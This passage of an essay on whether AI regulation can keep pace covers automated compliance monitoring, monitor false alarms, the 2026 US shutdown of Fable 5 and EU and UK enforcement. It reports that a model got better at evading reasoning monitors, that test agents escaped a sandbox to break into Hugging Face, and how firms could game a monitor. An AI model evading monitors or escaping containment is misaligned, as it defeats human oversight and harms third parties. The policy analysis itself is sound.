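Some European experts think debates like this one focus too much on drafting. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a "Policy Delphi" on the future of AI regulation in Europe in *Governing rapid technological change*. A Delphi study questions a panel of experts in several rounds, usually to bring them towards agreement, but a Policy Delphi also tries to bring out their disagreements.

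The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. In the first round, 22 of them judged how likely and how desirable various developments were. The second round, which focused on specific policies, had 19 respondents, 12 of whom had also taken part in the first. The 29 participants were mostly academics, think-tank staff and EU policymakers. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

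In the first round, 81% thought AI would probably or very probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. In the second, the panel rated how much each of six things would help keep the AI Act future-proof, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). These are the average scores, based on 18 answers:

| What would keep the AI Act future-proof | Average score |
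|---|---|
| Enough resources for the authorities that enforce it | 4.4 |
| Updates through implementing and delegated acts | 3.9 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 3.6 |
| A risk-based approach | 3.6 |
| Standards developed with industry | 3.6 |
| Test environments where companies can try out AI under supervision | 3.4 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that future-proof regulation depends more on enforcement and political commitment than on the technical details of the law. Several respondents gave the EU's data protection law as an example. Its wording is broad enough to cover chatbots, but they thought the authorities had enforced it weakly.

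With only 18 answers, the small differences in the lower half of the table aren't meaningful. The lead for enforcement is larger, and it seems plausible that a panel with more people from industry would have agreed on it, since companies also want to know how authorities will apply a law. Still, the study measures only what experts believe, and most of these experts work in fields that tend to favour regulation. It also can't show that wording is unimportant, because even a well-funded inspectorate can't do much about a model that the law's threshold excludes.

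However, American budgets suggest the panel was worried about the right thing. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. At the centre's current budget, even a perfectly drafted law would depend on companies testing themselves. The House draft that would end the centre's powers after three years would also authorise $100 million for each of those years.

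### The case for slow laws

Speed may not be the right goal. One Delphi respondent remarked that democracies decide slowly because they have to consult all groups in society. For example, if a hiring program rejects more older applicants than younger ones, employers, trade unions and older workers will disagree about how large a gap the law should allow. They need time to notice a draft, understand it and object. A government that skips this step gets a rule sooner, but the people with the least time and money have the least say in it. That reduces human control in the broad sense, even if the rule is good.

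People also need to know what the law will be next year. A company that sells medical software may need many months to redesign a product and test it again, and if the rules change every quarter it may never finish. Large companies can pay for a permanent compliance team, so frequent changes tend to hurt their smaller competitors. (Hassabis would exempt everyone whose models aren't at the frontier, which deals with most of this problem for his own proposal.)

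Early mistakes can also last, and Ramzanali and Lenhart think this happened with privacy law in the United States. In 1988, Congress passed a law to protect video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. It passed other narrow laws for bank records, health data and so on, one sector or scandal at a time. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt", comparing it to the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline and have to fix later. They want Congress to create a new expert agency instead of passing more narrow laws.

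This history can also support the opposite conclusion. A federal advisory committee recommended general privacy principles in 1973, and Congress applied them to federal agencies the next year but never to business as a whole. Americans have waited more than fifty years for a careful, comprehensive law, and the narrow laws have at least given them some protection in the meantime. Another Delphi respondent worried that the AI market, too, could settle into an unsafe state while lawmakers wait.

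Moving slowly seems easiest to defend for choices about values, such as the one about older applicants. A new model doesn't make those choices out of date, and a few more months of argument may well improve them. Delay is much harder to defend for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a two-year-old test may be worthless. Officials can also replace a hurried test that turns out to be useless or too strict, at some cost to the companies that had to take it.

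## Could machines check compliance in real time?

An up-to-date test does little good if nobody runs it often enough. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an annual independent audit starting in 2028, but The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the profession supposed to do these audits doesn't exist yet. An AI agent can also take thousands of actions in the time an auditor needs to read a company's safety plan. Some people therefore want software that checks compliance continuously and stops a breach before a person could.

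### The parts of an automatic check

Suppose a cloud company's AI agents manage its customers' servers, and the law forbids the agents from deleting customer data without an employee's approval. An automatic check for compliance with that rule has four parts.

| Part | In the example | For AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable rule | A deletion is a breach if the data belongs to a customer and the approval field is empty | Companies write permissions like this for their own agents, but no major AI law appears to have an official version in code |
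| Continuous reporting | The company sends the regulator every deletion and approval as it happens | Laws require logs, incident reports and audits, but no live feed |
| Automated monitoring | The regulator's software compares each deletion with the rule | Developers monitor their own models, and researchers have built tools that read compliance documents |
| Automatic limit | The software blocks the deletion or cuts off the agent's access | Developers use their own blocks and isolated test environments, but limits that a law would trigger are only proposals |

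Most existing monitoring is private, so the company chooses the rule, watches for breaches and decides what to do about them. Companies also have a reason not to look too closely, since a detailed record of near misses is useful to anyone who wants to sue them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) proposes legal protection for companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly.

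*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes what a complete system might look like. A program called the Inspector checks current information about an AI system for breaches. It might report, for example, that a dataset has too many errors to meet the AI Act's rules on training data. A second program, the Mechanic, then tries to fix the problem, perhaps by correcting the data and retraining the model, and the Inspector checks again. If the two programs get stuck in a loop, the software that runs them could pause the AI system. A regulator could own the Inspector while the developer owned the Mechanic, which would let outsiders check compliance without seeing all of the company's secrets.

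Marino and Lane think some form of automated checking is inevitable because AI systems change too often for people to check by hand. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that one compliance assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. A company could afford that once a year, but one that updates its system every day would never have a current assessment. Still, "inevitable" seems too strong, because a regulator could tell the company to make updates less often.

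Nobody has built a complete system that checks compliance and repairs failures in real time. Marino and Lane say researchers still need a reliable way to verify information from outside suppliers without direct access to their models and data. They also need an Inspector that can examine models, data and documents together, and tools to repair problems that nobody has yet solved by any method. One of these problems is human oversight, a gap that matters if the purpose is to keep people in control.

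*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes automated checks that run "at the exact cycle speed of algorithmic deployment". The main one is a tripwire that halts a release if the model fails any critical safety check. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 on four checks and 20 on refusing to help with biological weapons. Its average of 80 might look like a pass, but the tripwire would halt its release, and engineers facing a deadline couldn't overrule the result. This is a sensible way to deal with commercial pressure, though someone still has to choose the critical checks and the pass marks, and that may be the company itself.

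### How well do AI checkers apply the law?

Marino, Hunter and colleagues tested language models in the Inspector's role. They had a small model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring programs, and steered it towards violations of the AI Act in about two thirds of them. Three legal experts and ten language models then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. It dates from 2025, so current models may well do better.

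OpenAI's o3 mini did less well. It was more lenient than the median expert on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on only 2%, and leniency is the more dangerous kind of error in a compliance check. The experts also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, two experts gave a 5 and the third gave a 1, so it isn't clear what score a machine should have given.

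The researchers used a cheap model to write the documents, which described invented safeguards for systems that don't exist. Legal experts typically rated them 4 out of 5 for plausibility. A dishonest company could fake similar ones, and an Inspector that read only documents might approve a stop button that nobody had built.

Tools that specialise in the AI Act aren't reliably better than general ones. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a contest with 110 questions about the Act, run by the regulatory services firm regenold. Only two of the five specialist assistants consistently beat the off-the-shelf systems. The questions used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, but the Digital Omnibus changed it in July, during the contest, so an assistant could do well without knowing the new deadlines. Someone has to update software that applies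 the law when the law changes, so the pacing problem returns on a smaller scale.

KPMG used 100 AI agents alongside human auditors to examine the accounts of a company in Britain's FTSE 250 share index, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), in *Grant Thornton*. KPMG said the agents sometimes asked better questions than its accountants did. But when one agent tried to do the Inspector's job of matching a set of regulatory requirements to the company's documents, it failed and a person had to step in.

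### The flash crash and circuit breakers

Financial markets have used automatic limits for decades. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes and soon regained most of it. According to the US regulators' joint report, an investment company was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price. The program sold faster as trading volume rose. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, passed many of the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume further.

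*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) puts trading volume at almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. It also cites later research that found high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

At 2:45 pm an automatic mechanism at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover. No official could have decided to pause trading in time. Individual shares had no similar protection, and a few briefly traded for a penny.

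US regulators then introduced price limits for individual shares. Under the current system, shares in a large company normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the older circuit breakers for the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

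The evidence on circuit breakers is fairly good but mixed. Market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. On 24 August 2015, price limits on individual securities caused almost 1,300 halts, and halted shares made it harder to price the funds that held them.

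China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced circuit breakers that paused the market after a 5% fall and closed it after 7%. Both were triggered on the first day of trading. Three days later they closed the market after less than half an hour of trading, and the government suspended them that evening. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. If so, a badly chosen limit can help cause the panic it's supposed to prevent.

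AI regulators can learn from this precedent, but checking compliance is harder than triggering a circuit breaker. Circuit breakers respond to a public price and don't check whether anyone has obeyed the law. A five-minute pause does little harm to most traders. Exchanges can also cancel absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights.

Even in finance, AI may need new limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade, and research finding that such agents amplify herding, the tendency to copy others. The paper also reports that banks lack off switches for AI models and procedures for reporting the models' failures.

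Chesterman, in *Move Fast and Break Things*, suggests that legal tools designed for people may work only if everything slows down, for example by adding an artificial delay to trading algorithms. But speed is much of what makes these systems valuable. Chesterman thinks slowing everything down is unsustainable, and expects AI to play some role in investigating breaches and upholding the law. Regulators don't have to slow everything equally, though. The cloud company could easily tolerate a 24-hour wait before an agent permanently deletes a backup, but not before it blocks a hacker.

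### Ten thousand false alarms

Rare harms are hard to monitor even with a very accurate tool. Suppose the cloud company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that a monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 = about 10,000 a day

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes a person five minutes to review, the company needs about 830 hours of review a day, or just over 100 people working eight-hour shifts. The monitor also misses one harmful action every ten days or so. To have only one false alarm for each true one, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand harmless actions to one in a million.

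People who see a thousand alarms for every real one may also stop reading them. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that, before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

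The company could add a second monitor that reviews only the alarms. If it also catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, about 110 alarms a day remain, which is nine hours of work. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Amin and colleagues warn that AI evaluators can share unfounded confidence, and the same trick may well get past two monitors built on similar models.

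Another option is to block every flagged action and review only those that draw complaints. Banks do something similar when they decline a suspicious card payment. In the example, the company would lose one harmless action in a thousand, which many customers would accept. That loss would be harder to accept in a hospital, where the blocked action might be an urgent change to a prescription.

The 99% figure also assumes that the agents aren't trying to avoid the monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, though Mowshowitz doubts this will last. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's own security tests escaped their isolated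 environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One miss every ten days is far too many when a company can't reverse the harm.

### Can software judge "reasonable care"?

A program can easily detect an empty approval field, but it's much harder to write code that checks whether someone took "reasonable care", because people apply such words case by case and often disagree. Marino and Lane accept that grey areas in compliance would threaten their whole approach.

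One reply is to write clearer laws. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* calls for the trigger for government action to be as black-and-white as possible, mainly so that officials can't use it against companies they dislike. It points to Anthropic's draft bill, which sets its threshold by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. Software could check whether a disaster had met that threshold, but a regulator trying to prevent the disaster would have to predict the harm, which takes judgement even when the threshold is a number.

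Perhaps an AI inspector could judge whether a developer has taken reasonable care, but it would need to be able to tell good safety work from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. Random guessing would match or beat the model about 3% of the time.

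These were also fairly clear cases, because Baig and colleagues used only judgements that the researchers were highly confident in. The test measures how well models choose research projects, not how well they enforce the law, so it is only indirect evidence. But it suggests that models in 2026 were better at comparing a document with a legal text than at judging whether a safety plan was good.

A more modest reply is that software can check the parts of a duty that are easy to code and leave the rest to people. This seems right, and it would save inspectors a lot of dull work. But clear rules can miss harms that no single company causes. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each used a program that set its price based on the other's, and together the programs pushed the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million. A check of either seller alone would probably have found nothing wrong.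 Chesterman has a similar worry about pricing software that keeps prices high without an agreement between the firms.

### Gaming the monitor and trusting it too much

Once companies know what a monitor measures, they have a reason to improve their score instead of the behavior it is meant to reflect. If the cloud company must keep unapproved deletions near zero, it can have an employee approve all deletions in advance every morning. The approval field is then always filled in, even though no one has considered any of the deletions.

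Regulators can respond by changing the measures without warning and having people inspect a random sample of actions. A sample of 100 actions a day would almost never include one of the 10 harmful ones in the example. But if it included a few deletions, an inspector would soon notice that they all had the same approval from 8 a.m. that day.

A monitor that works well creates a different problem, because people may hand control over to it. Marino and Lane expect that legal compliance will ultimately depend on algorithms instead of human oversight. They want repaired systems to go back into use automatically, since waiting for a person to test them would lose some of the speed. In the audit business, David Gartside of Grant Thornton compares the danger to drivers' complacency in partly self-driving cars, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. A person who sees only the end of a process may not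 be able to spot a basic error made at the start. (How well people perform as overseers is a large question of its own.)

Stock-market circuit breakers suggest a good compromise. People set the limits publicly and in advance, and the machine can pause trading but can't decide who gets to trade. An AI monitor could likewise be allowed to stop an action but not to approve a new model or rewrite a rule. The United Arab Emirates similarly lets AI report a breach but not impose the penalty. Even the power to stop things can do damage, because whoever controls the monitor could use it to shut down a rival's or critic's system.

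### Is measurement more important than speed?

In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, written for the Wharton business school, Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track the harms AI causes.

Such a system would need to count how often AI is used as well as the harms it causes. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reports of AI harm double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, but people may also be using it twice as much or reporting harm more often. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars, but they can't calculate a similar rate for hiring software because nobody knows how many hiring decisions it influences. Continuous reporting could help a lot with measuring use, even if nobody used it to stop anything in real time. The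 cloud company in the example can easily count its agents' 10 million actions, although it can't know that 10 of them were harmful unless someone has checked.

Independent checks are harder to arrange. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan notes in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that outside evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. They may also lack the computing power to check the companies' claims. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warns that only people with access to enough AI chips can do the research needed to hold the labs accountable. A live feed from a company would be of limited use to a regulator who lacked the computing power to analyse it or couldn't tell whether it was complete.

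Esmer and Ozel's priority seems right for harms that build up gradually. If a hiring program rejects too many older applicants, an accurate figure once a year is more useful than a live stream of complaints that nobody can interpret. The same priority seems wrong for an agent copying its own weights to an outside server, because the copy may have been running for months by the time the annual figures come out.

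## What can governments do without waiting for a new law?

A government can act against an AI model without a new statute if it can make an existing law fit. In June 2026 the United States took two of the most capable models off the market within hours of sending a letter. This is probably the best test so far of whether the law can change what AI developers do.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told security agencies to design a "voluntary framework" within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.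 The framework would therefore exclude a model that was likely to escape its developer's control but was mediocre at hacking.

The order expressly stated that this was not mandatory licensing. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An analysis in Just Security adds that the administration couldn't lawfully have required licences without a statute.

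Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government used a statute. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

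The two sides disagree about the reason. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic on this in an open letter. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, both the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so the reviews did not prevent the dispute.

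Fortune (2026) reported that after two weeks, Commerce allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. DW reports that Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

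OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June after a government request, without needing a letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Is using an AI model an export?

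Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without a public draft or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But no earlier letter had been nearly as broad as this one, and Rozenshtein says it was the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

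Has Anthropic exported anything when a German programmer living temporarily in Boston asks Fable 5 to find a bug? The model runs on a server, and the programmer receives its answer but never its weights or source code.

Under the export rules, it may have. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question counts as a release. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if the law already clearly covered it.

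Commerce could reply that the programmer's employer might send the model millions of questions and train a rival on the answers, a process called distillation. But the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in America as an export, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of effort.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers, such as the information needed to build a cyber weapon, are themselves controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers. To justify cutting the programmer off from help with an ordinary bug, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate that help from the controlled answers, which is the point the two sides disputed.

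The letter was also weak because one of the provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a list of countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied to Germans and Canadians too. The legal basis seems plausible enough for an emergency but shaky as a permanent way to regulate AI. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule.

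### When does "voluntary" become licensing?

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto licensing system", and used the phrase again in the title of an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*. Conner concedes that no single step created such a system. The order was voluntary, the export controls applied to one company, and OpenAI agreed to its limited release. But the government now tests the leading models, helps decide who gets them early, and has shown what can happen to a developer that refuses a request. Other developers will therefore probably agree to requests that are officially voluntary.

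Critics outside the left make this complaint too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used almost the same words in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, and thought the new regime would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes AI executives who had supported deregulation and were now asking for formal rules. They had some reason to ask, since a formal licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal.

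However, "licensing" overstates the system's reach, because the label fits OpenAI and Anthropic much better than it fits the whole field. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Commerce could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, but it couldn't switch off a Chinese model that thousands of people had already copied. Smaller American developers may also stay out, since Semafor found that firms outside the government's briefings might not know enough about the framework to join.

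### What the government has refused to disclose

The White House finished the framework by the start of August and told a few companies that it wouldn't publish it. Nobody has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't check what the government tested.

On 1 September the nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as it explains in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The parties reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to hand over the key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds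 All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long;
- 28 messages to AI labs, mostly emails, naming the partners cleared for early access;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on the legal authority for the framework.

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. It also claimed protection for the president's communications and legal advice.

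The public also gets less information than before. In June, officials told the federal AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a detailed test of hacking skills could help hackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But these reasons don't justify hiding how much notice a company gets before a shutdown, or how it can appeal. Conner gives a hypothetical example in which the government, before an election, approves one party's national committee as a trusted partner and leaves out the other's, without telling anyone. There's no evidence that this has happened, but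 if it did, voters might never find out, so they would have little control over how the government was using its power over AI.

### Speed and its price

Supporters of acting without a new law can point to results no legislature has matched. The Commerce Department stopped two models within hours, and nineteen days later it had commitments on security and future releases from a leading developer. OpenAI changed its launch plans without a formal order. Conner, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If Fable 5 had really been helping people build cyber weapons, a year of debate in Congress would have been too slow.

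It is much less clear whether the shutdown made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, an attacker could have switched to one of them, while defenders lost a useful tool. The order also locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the safeguards. The public can't tell whether the shutdown helped because the government disclosed no specific threat. So the episode is good evidence that a government can change what companies do, but it gives little reason to expect that the government will pick the right changes.

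*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) described this way of governing before any of it happened to an AI company. Presidents regulate the economy with their own powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies, partly because judges supervise these powers less strictly. Meyer and Sitaraman find this less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules. They also think presidents will do it more often, because courts now scrutinise agencies more closely. This is a problem for people who wanted courts to restrain regulators, since a president has a good reason to send a letter if an agency would need years to make a rule that survives in court.

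The June case fits the description fairly well. The public learned what the letter contained only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The terms that ended the shutdown came from private talks, so the next company can't tell what would satisfy the government. Within ten days, the administration went from saying it had no power to license models to switching two of them off, and it could reverse itself again as quickly.

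A longer-term problem is the regulatory debt that Ramzanali and Lenhart saw building up in American privacy law. They think the June actions added to it, because the government regulated a new technology with a law written for other purposes.

Export law was written mostly with weapons, chips and other goods in mind. If Commerce argues that answering a foreigner's question with an AI model is an export, a company that sells ordinary accounting software online may reasonably wonder whether it needs a licence too. Commerce would have to write exceptions, and courts would have to interpret them. If the courts rejected the argument, the government would have no emergency power ready for the next model, and Congress would have felt less pressure to write a proper law because the workaround seemed to work.

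Shortcuts can still be worth taking in an emergency, provided someone makes up for them later. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a sensible way to do that. The executive would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal. Commerce could have met these conditions without losing much time, since explaining a decision that officials have already thought through takes an afternoon. The Fable 5 controls lasted less than 30 days, so they would not have needed renewal. The Atlantic Council also wants public criteria for restricting a model. The administration could publish those now, but only Congress could bind the next administration to them.

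### Taking a developer to court

Governments can also sue. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A lawsuit is quick to start, and if the danger is urgent, a judge can order a company within days to stop what it is doing. A final judgment, with appeals, can take years, which is too slow to control a particular model, but the early stages can still be valuable. California can ask OpenAI for internal emails and test results, and a judge can order the company to produce them if it resists. The public may see some of this evidence at trial. Under the federal framework, by contrast, companies volunteer information, and the public never sees it.

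The word "foreseeable" also lets old law keep up with new technology to some extent. Before July, a developer could perhaps have argued that nobody expected test agents to attack another company. That argument will be much harder to make next time, even if no legislature changes the law. But the law adapts this way only after an incident, and OpenAI may still win. Its lawyers could argue, for example, that its safeguards met industry standards, which would be a problem if those standards were too low.

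### The EU starts with questions

The EU already has a law written for AI, so it doesn't need to rely on laws written for other purposes. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

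The Commission's questions look timid compared with Commerce's letter, and they came about four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, but they are part of a published procedure. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, demand changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a formal request. A company knows roughly what comes next and can challenge the decision in court.

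However, companies won't worry for long about a power that the Commission never uses. Several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go through the whole sequence, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

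The fines alone may not frighten the largest developers. The maximum of 3% of turnover is €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion. By comparison, Anthropic sought a stock market valuation of about $1.5 trillion this autumn, according to Kornbluh. A developer seeking that kind of valuation would probably worry more about losing access to European customers.

### Voluntary testing in Britain

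Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release when developers agree to provide them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Because testing is voluntary, the institute could start work in 2023 without waiting for a statute, and it has since tested models from most of the leading developers.

But a company that submits its models voluntarily can also stop. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company released the model on 1 September only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. A limited release lowers some risks, such as misuse by anonymous criminals, but it does less to prevent a model from evading its operator's control, which can happen at a vetted company too. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, the institute had no legal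 power to require it to submit the model.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a statute. This would deal with refusals, but it could also make companies less open. The Atlantic Council warns that in American testing, a developer may stop sharing anything it doesn't have to if its disclosures can trigger enforcement. An engineer who would happily discuss a strange test result with a research institute may want a lawyer present if the institute can block the release. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on what companies volunteer. Britain could require developers to submit every model above a certain capability and leave the informal conversations as they are.

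The American framework may stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments, though Conner lists this among the framework's open questions. If it does, a British law might require an American company to hand over a model that the US government doesn't want it to share abroad.

### Who would do the testing?

All of these routes depend on officials who can tell a dangerous model from an impressive one. By Kornbluh's figures, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends 210 times as much on overseeing drugs as the American testing centre's entire budget. The British government gave the forerunner of its institute £100 million in 2023, more than the American centre would get in ten years at its current budget. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them promote AI or coordinate policy rather than check frontier models.

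The comparison with drugs is a little unfair. The FDA oversees thousands of medicines and the factories that make them, while only a few companies build frontier models. The American centre also isn't the government's only source of expertise, since the NSA runs the classified tests and doesn't publish what it spends on them. But even if testing AI needs only a tenth of what the FDA spends on drugs, the centre has about a twentieth of the money it needs.

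Governments need skilled staff as well as money. In April the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with the company. The Atlantic Council noted in the summer that the centre still had no confirmed director. People who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them, so a government that also makes the job insecure will find it hard to recruit them.

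Drug regulators partly solved their funding problem by charging the industry. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on medicines, and AI developers could easily afford similar fees. But the United States would need a new law to impose them.

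## Can countries agree quickly enough?

Even if Congress passed such a law and fully funded the American testing centre, the centre couldn't demand a model that a Chinese company had trained and used only in China. Many politicians therefore worry that strict rules at home will cause their country to fall behind without making anyone much safer.

This worry is more reasonable for some rules than for others. The EU's AI Act covers any hiring program sold in Germany, whether American or German, so obeying it doesn't put the German company at a disadvantage there. But a limit on how companies train models or use them internally binds only the companies that the country can regulate. People could lose control of a model before it is released, so these limits are among the most important rules, and countries are most reluctant to adopt them alone.

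### A race between two countries

Suppose countries A and B each choose between regulating frontier AI strictly and racing to build it first. The numbers below represent how well each country does overall and are only illustrative.

| | B regulates | B races |
|---|---|---|
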